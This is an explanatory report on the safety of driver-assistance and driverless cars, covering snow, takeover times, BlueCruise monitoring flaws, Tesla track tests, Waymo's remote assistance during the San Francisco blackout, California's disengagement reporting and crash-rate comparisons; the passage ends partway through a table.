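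### What current systems do in snow

Most Level 2 systems rely on the driver to adjust to road conditions. Adaptive cruise control typically does not lower its set speed on a slippery road, and stability control responds only after a skid has begun. Lane centring often switches off when snow covers the lines, and a radar caked in slush usually triggers a message that cruise control and emergency braking are unavailable. The message is a clear warning, but the driver loses these features when they could be useful. Lane centring is less predictable when snow covers only part of the lines, because the software may follow the edge of a rut or a snowbank instead.

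A driverless car with a prior map can still find its position when snow hides the lane lines. But human drivers often follow the ruts left by earlier traffic, so three mapped lanes may become two. The planner then has to choose between the mapped lane and the ruts. Keeping to the mapped lane could put the wheels on one side of the car in a rut and those on the other side on loose snow, with different grip.

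The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing in snow and other winter conditions in late November. Its new Ojai taxis have equipment intended to perform better in bad weather. No public results yet show how the cars set their speed on ice.

Hills make that choice more important. On a downhill slope, part of the available friction goes to counteracting gravity, so the braking distance is approximately v²/(2g(μ − s)), where s is the gradient. At 30 mph, a 5% slope on ice with a μ of 0.1 doubles the braking distance to about 183 metres. On a 10% slope, μ − s is zero and the brakes can't stop a moving car, so the car has to detect the ice before it starts down the hill.

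## Handing control back, stopping, or asking for help

A car that comes to an icy hill or a closed lane its software can't handle needs a fallback. In a car with partial automation (Level 2), the driver takes over. A driverless car (Level 4) has to stop by itself or get advice from a person in a remote centre. Drivers can be too slow or too distracted to take over, a stopped car can become an obstacle, and remote staff can get more requests than they can answer.

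### How long a driver needs

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). Most of their experiments concern Level 3 cars, whose drivers are allowed to look away from the road, but a Level 2 driver often gets no request.

*Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* divides a takeover into three stages, in which the driver reacts, takes hold of the controls and steadies the car. Together they have to fit into the time the hazard leaves:

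time available = (distance to the hazard − minimum safe distance) / speed

A car travelling at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) needs at least 61 metres to brake hard and stop before hitting a stopped vehicle. If the car warns its driver 160 metres away, the driver has (160 − 61) / 31.3 = 3.2 seconds before hard braking must begin. If the warning comes at 100 metres, the driver has 1.2 seconds.

The average driver takes about 2.7 seconds to respond to a request to take over, according to *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*. With a warning at 160 metres, that driver would stop with half a second to spare, and a somewhat slower one would hit the vehicle. Reactions were quicker in some experiments. In the small study *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, average reaction times ranged from 0.4 to 2.1 seconds,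 depending on the scene and the display. But people in an experiment expect something to happen, so they may react faster than a driver an hour into a quiet motorway trip.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning but most safely with seven. A car at 70 mph travels 219 metres in seven seconds, which is further than the distance at which many cars can reliably identify a stopped vehicle. In another experiment, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds of warning, which is at least 500 metres at that speed. Only a map or a roadworks feed could give that much warning.

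Real cars can give drivers too little warning to take over in time. *Research on Takeover Safety* tested two real cars in situations that their steering couldn't handle. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. An average driver who relied on these requests would have taken control about two seconds after the car crossed the line. NHTSA makes a similar complaint about Tesla's FSD, saying that its warnings of poor visibility came just before a crash or not at all.

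### What BlueCruise counted as attention

A driver who is already watching the road needs much less time to take over. BlueCruise's driver camera therefore triggers an alert when the driver looks away for five continuous seconds. If that alert is only visual and the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the car adds a second type of alert three seconds later.

The NTSB found that very brief glances at the road restarted this countdown. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look, the driver glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The software could classify the driver as attentive based on these glances, although they were too short for the driver to recognise a stopped Honda.

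BlueCruise had alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and probably already in view, so there was ample time to stop. But the alert concerned only where the driver was looking, and a glance at the road was enough to clear it. The car gave no indication of an obstacle ahead.

Euro NCAP's rules are stricter. To earn full credit, a car must also detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. A system that met the European rule should have issued another warning, though this driver had already gone back to the screen after two warnings.

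In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. An image from inside the car shows a rectangular object in the driver's hand, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in a similar Mach-E and look at a phone held there. The software classified the gaze as "Front Windshield" whether the phone was upright or sideways.

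The camera is mounted on the steering column, where it can't detect an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It measures the direction of the driver's gaze, which is the same for a phone held there as for the road. It could also measure how far the eyes turn inwards, which they do to focus on something close. For a phone 60 cm away, the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight is about 6°, compared with almost zero for the road. Measuring that reliably at night would be difficult, and detecting the phone or the driver's grip on it may be easier.

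(The NTSB still considers Ford's camera an improvement on systems that only measure whether the driver is turning the wheel.)

### The recommendations and Ford's answer

In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change the driver monitoring in its new vehicles. It wants the system to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, detect when they are looking at a phone held in their line of sight to the road, and time its alerts to minimize how long they look away. The NTSB also wants BlueCruise to have tighter limits on speeding and to run only when automatic emergency braking (AEB) is on. Drivers can currently turn AEB off.

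It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, along with better crash records. It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that include a top speed for each system, based on what the system can do. If the guidelines limited BlueCruise to speeds at which Ford's adaptive cruise control (ACC) responds to stationary objects, hands-free driving would end at about 62 mph.

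Ford said on the day of the hearing that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. This doesn't answer the criticism of the design, since the countdown reset as Ford had programmed it to. Ford also called alcohol a key factor in both crashes, ArcaMax reported, but in San Antonio it was the driver of the stopped Honda who had been drinking.

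The NTSB requested written replies within 90 days, and Ford does not appear to have published one. According to The Wall Street Journal, Ford's confidential research from 2018 and 2019 had already shown that some drivers stopped paying attention or didn't respond to warnings to retake control. Ford says it then improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of the alerts. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers passed that mark in autumn 2026. The NTSB's recommendations cover only new vehicles, so adopting them would not by itself change the cars that drove those miles.

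### Three Tesla Model 3s on the same track

Even an attentive driver benefits from a warning that comes at a predictable point. Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, tested whether Autopilot provided one. The Duke University researchers, funded by the US Department of Transportation, borrowed three 2018 Model 3s through a car-sharing service. The same person drove all three in daylight in March 2020.

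In the lane-shift test, a painted yellow line moved the right-hand lane into the middle one, as at roadworks, and seven cones blocked the old lane. Each car approached ten times on Autopilot at 25 mph. In the curve test, the lane markings ended before two very sharp bends. Each car drove into the bends ten times at 35 mph while the driver ignored every alert.

| Result, out of 10 runs per car | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 |
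|---|---|---|---|
| Lane shift: avoided the cones | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lane shift: alerted the driver | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Curves: first alert about 37 m into the bends | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Curves: first alert about 194 m in | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Curves: first alert about 380 m in | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Car 2 headed for the cones in every run and gave no alert in seven of them. In the curves, the same car on the same track gave its first alert after either 37 metres or 380 metres, a difference of about 22 seconds at 35 mph. According to Tesla's documentation, an alert should follow within 0.4 seconds of losing the lane markings.

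Once the alerts started, their timing was very regular because a timer controls them. The second typically came 10 seconds after the first, and the last came 5 seconds later. The car then stopped safely in all 30 runs. The variation came from the earlier step, in which the software had to detect that it had lost the lane.

On a public highway, Car 2 drifted from side to side and repeatedly hit the rumble strips. In another track test, the driver set only cruise control and nudged each car towards the edge of the road. In half of the runs, the car neither sounded an alarm nor steered back, although its lane-departure assistance was on.

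The study can't establish why Car 2 was worse. The car had a different computer chip, all-wheel drive and newer software, which had arrived the evening before testing began. Bauchwitz and Cummings found some signs that brightness affected where the alerts came, but their cameras adjusted exposure automatically, which could have hidden some of the variation in brightness. The software is long out of date, so the failure rates don't apply to current Teslas. Still, the results show that one successful handover is weak evidence that the next will come at the same point.

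### Stopping in the lane

When a driverless car can't continue, it has to reach a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, by itself. The risk is minimal only compared with the other stops the car can still manage. With all its sensors working, it may be able to reach a side street or the hard shoulder. If it has lost its view to the side, crossing two lanes to get there could be more dangerous than stopping where it is.

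Suppose a robotaxi loses a sensor at 65 mph, 400 metres before the next safe place to pull over. To get there, it must drive for about 14 seconds with poorer information. A gentle stop in the lane takes only 8 seconds, but the car then stays there until it recovers or somebody moves it. If the lane normally carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and recovery takes 20 minutes, about 400 vehicles will approach from behind. The first few are in the most danger, because no queue has formed to slow them down.

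Each of those vehicles then meets a stationary car in a fast lane, which Ford's ACC is designed to ignore at 70 mph. Stopping can therefore be the least risky option for one automated car and still create the situation that another handles worst. Waymo's cars don't currently pose this problem on freeways. They used freeways in five of the company's 13 operating areas until Waymo suspended freeway operations in November, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

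Speeds are lower on city streets, and a stopped robotaxi there is more likely to cause a jam or a minor collision. When the Los Angeles Times reviewed federal data for Los Angeles County, Waymo had reported 186 crashes there so far in 2026. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of them (44%) and driving straight in 65 (35%). Just over 80% of the crashes caused no apparent injuries.

These figures don't show who was at fault. "Stopped" covers both a car waiting at a red light and one that has halted for no good reason in the middle of a junction. In one case, a truck hit a Waymo from behind at a light, which suggests the truck driver was to blame. In another, an emergency vehicle hit a Waymo that had moved over for it, and blame is harder to assign without knowing how much room the Waymo had given it. Locations and other details that could settle such questions are redacted from the public reports.

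The share of crashes that happen while the cars are stopped also means little without knowing how much of the time they are stopped. If a taxi is stationary for 40% of its working day, at lights and kerbs, then chance alone would put about 40% of its crashes in that time, which is close to the 44% reported.

### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance can get a driverless car moving again, or keep it from stopping for long. Waymo employs "fleet response" agents who answer questions from its cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A typical request goes through these steps:

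1. The software detects something it can't interpret with enough confidence, such as a traffic light with no lamp lit.
2. The car sends a question to the remote centre and waits.
3. An assistant checks the scene and answers.
4. The software uses the answer to choose what to do. The car still steers and brakes by itself.
5. If the car still can't continue, the company sends someone to retrieve it.

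The process can fail at any of these steps. A car that drives between cones because its software has misread a closure may never send a question. In Austin, a Waymo sent a question about a school bus, and the assistant gave the wrong answer. During the San Francisco power outage, local connectivity problems delayed some answers, according to a Waymo spokesperson in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025).

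The number of assistants sets another limit. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If requests jump to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 10 minutes for an answer. (These numbers are invented, and in practice the size of the fleet limits the backlog, since a waiting car sends no further questions.)

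A company can staff its remote assistance centre for ordinary days because cars in different streets usually run into trouble at different times, but a power outage gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests spiked and became backlogged. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

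The table combines the account that Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission with the city's records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to detect dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| about 5:00 p.m. | requests for confirmation rise far above the normal level |
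| 5:14 p.m. | an ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| about 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | the city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, at most 64, someone had to retrieve it.

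Waymo says the total of 1,593 includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, and that it can't always determine whether a car needed the help. So the total isn't a count of failures at dark signals alone. The 96% figure isn't very reassuring, because a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives on counts as resolved. Waymo hasn't published how long the stops lasted or where they occurred, and the city has no access to those details.

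SFMTA acknowledges that the city's records are incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency. They list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stalled Waymo blocked public transport. Waymo told the commission that it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, while the city counted at least four involving driverless cars.

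Emergency staff also had trouble reaching the company. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The hotline had also failed earlier, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response, according to SFMTA. Adding staff to handle the cars' requests for help would not have fixed this, because the dispatchers were using a separate phone line.

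Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. That was sensible for a small fleet, but the company kept the practice as the fleet grew. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there need confirmation less often.

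This should shorten the queue, but more cars will cross dark junctions without requesting help. That is probably the right choice if the cars handle those junctions as well as Waymo says. The change also depends on somebody marking the area quickly. By Waymo's timeline, five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, which would have been plenty of time to mark the area, but there would be no such warning in an earthquake.

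Regulators first asked for information. At a conference before the commission in January, Waymo admitted to a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company initially treated the number of stops as confidential, then released it three weeks later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules on the accountability and responsiveness of remote drivers.

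The city asked both state agencies to go further. It wants companies to write emergency plans that match their fleet size, test them in exercises with local agencies, and disclose where and for how long their cars get stuck. Waymo told the commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University disagrees and says regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

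Koopman's demand is reasonable, and a company could meet much of it without waiting for a disaster. It could send its remote centre a simulated surge of requests, cut some of the connections, and measure how long the cars would wait. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the commission approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. Unless each car sends fewer requests, a larger fleet will need more assistants in an emergency, when some assistants may be unable to get to work.

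## What disengagement reports and road tests count

When a person takes over from a self-driving system in time, there is usually no crash to investigate. But from 2014 to 2026, California required companies to report takeovers that happened while they were testing automated cars. Motoring clubs and researchers have made similar counts for cars with partial automation (Level 2). These counts run to hundreds or thousands of events, far more than any list of serious crashes. But most of the events are minor, and only a very small share involve a closed ramp or a stopped lorry.

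### What California required

Every company with a permit to test automated cars on California's public roads had to file an annual report for the twelve months to 30 November. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode either because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with nobody at the wheel, the second reason covered any danger to the car, its occupants or the public.

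That second reason leaves a lot to judgement. A test driver who brakes because a lorry looks too close may have prevented a crash or interrupted a safe manoeuvre. Each company had its own definition of a reportable takeover, according to Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. Waymo, for example, simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over and leaves out cases where nothing bad would have happened.

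For each disengagement, the company gave the date, the vehicle, the type of road and whether a driver was on board. It also stated whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the disengagement. In a free-text field, the company was to describe the cause in language that a non-technical person could understand, including any weather, roadworks or road surface that played a part. Companies also reported how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

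The reports left out:

- driving under a deployment permit, which includes Waymo's paid driverless service
- Level 2 systems such as Tesla's FSD and Ford's BlueCruise
- testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation

A robotaxi company's record therefore became less complete as its service grew, because more of its driving fell outside the testing rules.

### The figures for 2025

Test cars drove more than 9 million miles on California's roads between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The year before, they drove 4,498,066 miles, about 12% of them without a safety driver, according to the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The year before that, the total was also over 9 million. These changes mainly reflect which companies were testing and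 how much.

The department warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies, but people still use them to judge companies. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Nuro was about to launch a robotaxi service with Uber, and the group cited the drop as evidence that the technology was unproven.

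Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing it with a rival, and a threefold drop is large enough to deserve an explanation. But the ratio alone isn't enough to tell whether Nuro's software got worse or the company moved its tests to harder streets to prepare for the new service.

### How little the descriptions contain

Khan and colleagues studied all 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023. Only 4% of the descriptions were distinct, and the rest were repeats. Test drivers started 86% of the disengagements, some purely out of caution. The table lists the causes as the researchers coded them and leaves out reports with no known cause.

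| Category | Share of reports | Most common cause in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% | wrong estimate of what other road users would do |
| Planning | 21% | problem with the planned motion |
| Perception | 17% | inaccurate detection of an object |
| System | 17% | hardware problem |
| Control | 11% | poor lane keeping |
| Localisation | 9% | discrepancy with the map |
| Outside the system | 1% | another road user behaving badly |

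These shares are unstable. Planning fell from about 30% of reports in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while prediction rose from 19% to 31%. Apple filed 73% of reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, so a change in its testing or wording could shift the overall shares. Companies also differed widely. In 2023, 95% of Motional's reports concerned system problems, and 85% of aiMotive's concerned perception. Their cars may have had such different weaknesses, but it is at least as likely that the companies gave their drivers different phrases to choose from.

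Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used machine learning to look for patterns in the 2023 reports. The analysis had four steps:

1. Ward combined the state's three data files into one set of 6,584 reports and removed repeated descriptions, which left 312.
2. A topic model treated each description as a mixture of ten topics, and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together.
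3. A clustering algorithm grouped descriptions with similar mixtures. Eight groups gave the best separation.
4. Ward named each group after its most common words, then counted how many of the original reports belonged to it.

The group Ward called "Safety Protocol Deviations" contained 3,566 reports, or 54% of the total. In 1,926 of these, a wrong prediction led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Ward concludes that fully automated cars are still far from ready to share the road with human drivers.

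Too much of the data comes from one company to support a conclusion about automated cars in general. About 60% of Apple's 3,194 reports for 2023, or roughly 1,900, concerned prediction, according to figures from Khan and colleagues. The largest single cause in Ward's analysis therefore probably comes almost entirely from Apple's standard wording, and Apple abandoned its car project in 2024.

Ward's method may also have put some reports of good weather in a bad-weather group. Ward named the group "Adverse Condition System Failures", and "weather" is among its most common words. One entry that Ward reproduces ends with "Non-inclement weather, dry roads, no other factors involved", but Ward's software removed "non-inclement" before the analysis and kept "weather". If other entries used the same template, they may have lost the word too.

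Even a person reading the entries would learn little from many of them. In another of Ward's examples, the driver took over because the car had entered a "fallback trajectory state" immediately after engaging. A reader can't tell from this what was on the road. Ward also describes how Anderberg and Olsson tried to turn the reports into simulator tests. They found the descriptions very repetitive, and many lacked the information needed to reconstruct what had happened.

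### Stopped vehicles, closed roads and weather in the reports

A few entries clearly describe the situations in which self-driving systems repeatedly fail. Khan and colleagues summarise several from 2022, in which a vehicle had double-parked or stood too close to the lane, roadworks blocked the lane, or the automated car changed into a lane of stopped or slow traffic without slowing down.

In Khan and colleagues' classification, construction zones, obstacles in the car's path and unexpected road conditions together account for less than 1% of each year's reports with a known cause. The true share of stopped vehicles and road closures is probably higher, because companies might record a closed road as a map discrepancy, or a missed stopped car as inaccurate object detection. If every report in those two categories concerned a closure or a stopped vehicle, the share would rise to about 26%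 in 2022 and 10% in 2023, so the data don't show whether the problem is marginal or major.

For weather, even a rough estimate is impossible. The descriptions for 2022 and 2023 didn't clearly identify weather as a cause, so Khan and colleagues have no category for it. For 2014 to 2018, Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), whose work Khan and colleagues summarise, put weather, blocked lanes, construction and other road users into one category, which made up 12% of the disengagements they analysed. But they could analyse only 5,731 of almost 160,000 disengagements. Two companies had filed about 147,000 of the others and described every driver takeover simply as "operator takeover".

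Companies also choose when and where to test. A company that doesn't test in heavy rain will report no disengagements in heavy rain, even if its software would have performed badly.

### Why miles per disengagement can't rank companies

Suppose five companies use identical software and each drives a million test miles. In dense city traffic, cautious test drivers take over once every 1,000 miles. On quiet suburban roads, they take over once every 10,000 miles. (All these numbers are invented.)

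| Company | What it does differently | Reported disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing: city streets, cautious drivers, every takeover reported | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | drives 56% of its miles on quiet roads | 500 | 2,000 |
| C | tells drivers to wait longer, which halves the takeovers | 500 | 2,000 |
| D | leaves out half the takeovers after simulating them | 500 | 2,000 |
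| E | does all three | 125 | 8,000 |

Company B's total comes from 444,000 city miles and 556,000 quiet ones:

444,000 / 1,000 + 556,000 / 10,000 = 444 + 56 = 500

Company E appears eight times as good as company A, although their cars would behave identically on the same street. Company D can reasonably leave out takeovers that prevented nothing, since they are weak evidence of a fault, but its figure isn't comparable with one that includes every takeover. Company C's approach is the most worrying because its figure improves when its drivers let risky situations develop for longer. A regulator that rewarded high figures would therefore reward less careful testing.

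More careful drivers have the opposite effect. If company A told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt and takeovers doubled, its figure would fall to 500 miles per takeover, even though its tests became safer.

### What replaced the reports in 2026

California abolished disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, so the 2025 data are the last in the series. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports had not given meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies had lobbied for the change, opposing an expansion of disengagement reporting and arguing that other measures were more directly related to safety.

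California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the new system. What a company has to report depends on its permit.

| Report | Tests with a driver | Driverless tests | Public service or sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | yes | yes | yes |
| Miles driven | monthly | monthly | quarterly |
| Hard braking | monthly | monthly | no |
| System failures | monthly | no | quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
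| Immobilised vehicles | no | monthly | quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |

The largest improvement, in the last column, is that robotaxi companies now have to report the miles their cars drive in public service and each time a car becomes stuck. Monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. Companies must give the location of each stuck car to four decimal places of latitude and longitude, or about 11 metres. The city of San Francisco lacked that kind of detail after the 2025 power outage.

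The hard-braking reports are also promising. They cover cases on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph in which an automated car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). At 45 mph, stopping at exactly 5 m/s² takes 40 metres, so a car that starts braking 60 metres from a stopped van would not appear in the data, while one that starts at 30 metres would. The company must also report the type of object, its distance and the closing speed, which should make late braking for stopped vehicles much easier to find.

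But some of the most relevant failures could go unreported. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a system failure, which the department describes as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. If the software works as designed but fails to recognise a row of cones, a company could argue that nothing has malfunctioned.

Under that narrow reading, companies would leave out most of what they used to report. Khan and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, which attributed 69% to the system performing inadequately for the situation, such as missing an object or making a wrong prediction, and only 14% to outright hardware or software faults. The department could prevent these omissions by stating that a missed obstacle counts as a failure.

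A robotaxi driving smoothly between cones into a closed lane is an even harder failure to record, because the car doesn't brake hard or get stuck, and it may not hit anything. Since July, police have been able to report such cases by issuing a notice to the company when an automated car breaks a traffic law, but this helps only when an officer is there to see it. The company must pass the notice on to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority.

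According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can now restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. The new data could therefore lead to such restrictions.

### Road tests of supervised cars

California's reports don't cover Level 2 cars, so the evidence on how often their drivers have to step in comes mainly from outside testers.

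In 2020, AAA drove five cars with Level 2 systems about 4,000 miles on public roads. The cars were 2019 and 2020 models from BMW, Cadillac, Ford, Kia and Subaru. AAA recorded 521 events, or about one every 8 miles, and 73% of them involved trouble with lane keeping, such as drifting out of the lane or driving too close to one side of it.

AAA ran another test in 2025, this time in heavy traffic on Los Angeles-area freeways. Over 342 miles and about 16 hours, its cars had a notable event every 3.2 miles. Drivers had to intervene in 85% of these events. The most common problem was a poor response to another vehicle cutting in. Cars with hands-free systems went about 7 miles between events, while those with hands-on systems went about 2 miles.

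In 2024, AMCI Testing, a company that evaluates cars, drove a Tesla Model 3 using FSD for more than 1,000 miles on city streets, country roads, mountain roads and freeways in Southern California. The car ran version 12.5.1 and then 12.5.3, and the drivers had to intervene more than 75 times. That rate is out of date because Tesla began to release version 15 in November 2026.

| Test | Roads | What counted as an event | Average distance between events |
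|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, 2020 | public roads | any notable lapse, mostly in lane keeping | 8 miles |
| AMCI, 2024 | city, country, mountain and freeway | an intervention by the driver | 13 miles |
| AAA, 2025 | congested freeways | any notable lapse, with or without intervention | 3.2 miles |

AAA's two tests could have had almost the same rate of events per hour, even though the 2025 test had more events per mile. The cars in that test averaged about 21 mph, so they took roughly nine minutes to cover the average 3.2 miles between events. At 55 mph, a car would cover the earlier test's average of 8 miles between events in about the same time. Heavy traffic also contains far more vehicles that cut in, so the higher rate per mile doesn't show that Level 2 systems had become much worse.

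Researchers at the University of Queensland counted more than 500 events in 100 days of driving, or about five a day. This rate is even harder to compare with the others because it depends on how far the car drove each day.

Nuro's test cars drove 646 miles per disengagement, about 50 times as far as AMCI's Tesla went between interventions, but these tests don't show that Nuro's cars were 50 times as good. Nuro's own staff decided which takeovers to report and where to drive. AMCI had no reason to leave out an embarrassing intervention, and it chose its roads to challenge the system.

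These road tests are best at measuring common problems. In AAA's 2020 test, lane-keeping events came about once every 10 miles, so even a short drive would reveal the weakness. But a driver may not meet a stopped car in a fast lane for years. The same cars hit a simulated disabled vehicle in two-thirds of AAA's runs on a closed course, a failure that could easily have gone unseen in thousands of miles of ordinary driving. A carmaker could also halve its total number of events by improving lane centring, even if its cars still failed to brake for a stationary lorry.

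### Crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers

Crash rates seem to avoid these problems, because a collision is easier to define than a takeover. Kusano and colleagues (2025), mostly Waymo employees, compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated human crash rates in the same cities. The data covered Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

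Critics object that Waymo's own researchers did the work and that the comparison relies on an estimate of how often people crash. Human drivers often don't report minor collisions, whereas Waymo has to, so researchers must adjust the human figures upwards. If they adjust too much, the robotaxis look safer than they are. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without emergency braking, so Waymo would compare less well with sober drivers in new cars.

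These objections matter, but they are unlikely to account for such a large difference. Even if the true human rate of serious crashes were half the estimate, Waymo's rate would still be 70% lower. The result is good evidence that Waymo's cars were in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same streets.

A record of 56.7 million miles is much weaker evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on all American roads. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would bring an average of 0.7 deaths, so a fleet no safer than human drivers could have none. Philip Koopman has long argued that companies need far more mileage before they can claim to save lives.

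The study also can't show how well Waymo handles closed freeway lanes, because its data came from city streets and ended before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Even a later study with several times the mileage could miss this problem if it averaged freeways and city streets together.

### How a safer fleet can still fail

An average can hide a very bad result in a rare situation. Suppose a fleet's crash rate is one-fifth of the human rate in ordinary driving, but 20 times the human rate near closed lanes, and that closed lanes account for one mile in 1,000. If people crash equally often in both situations, the fleet's overall rate compared with theirs is:

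0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.22

The fleet still has 78% fewer crashes than human drivers. Its crash rate near closed lanes would have to be about 800 times the human rate to cancel out its advantage elsewhere. The company could therefore truthfully advertise an excellent safety record even if people working in closed lanes had good reason to fear its cars.

Many failures also never appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents that led to its November recall. A robotaxi that passes a school bus while children are boarding does not raise the crash rate unless it hits one of them. A car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes does not raise it either, although a patient could die as a result. A car may avoid a crash because it drove well, because other people reacted, or by luck.

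A recall covers every car that has a fault, including cars that have never been in a situation where the fault matters. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that an estimated 100% of the vehicles in the flooding recall had the defect. Any of them could have driven into deep water, but only a few came to a flooded road. The fleet's crash rate was low partly because floods are rare.

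This is why a regulator can reasonably ban self-driving cars from a road even if they crash less often than human drivers overall. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" when the state barred them. The department had to consider what could happen the next time a car entered a lane with workers in it, whether or not Waymo's average crash rate was worse than a human driver's.

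Such restrictions also affect later comparisons. When a company takes its cars off freeways or suspends service before a storm, the fleet stops driving in the conditions it handles worst. Its crash rate may then improve without any change to the software.

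## Why fixing one case does not fix similar ones

Waymo changed its software after its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in spring 2026, but from October they drove into closed lanes again. A fix can work for the incidents that prompted it and still do little to prevent the next one. How many similar cases it covers depends on why the system failed.

### Five causes of failure

A system generalises if it performs well in situations that differ from those its engineers built and trained it for. Only some failures at road ends, stopped vehicles and sudden changes in conditions are failures to generalise.

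| Cause | Example | Failure to generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate threshold | Ford's adaptive cruise control (ACC) ignores stationary objects from 62 mph | no |
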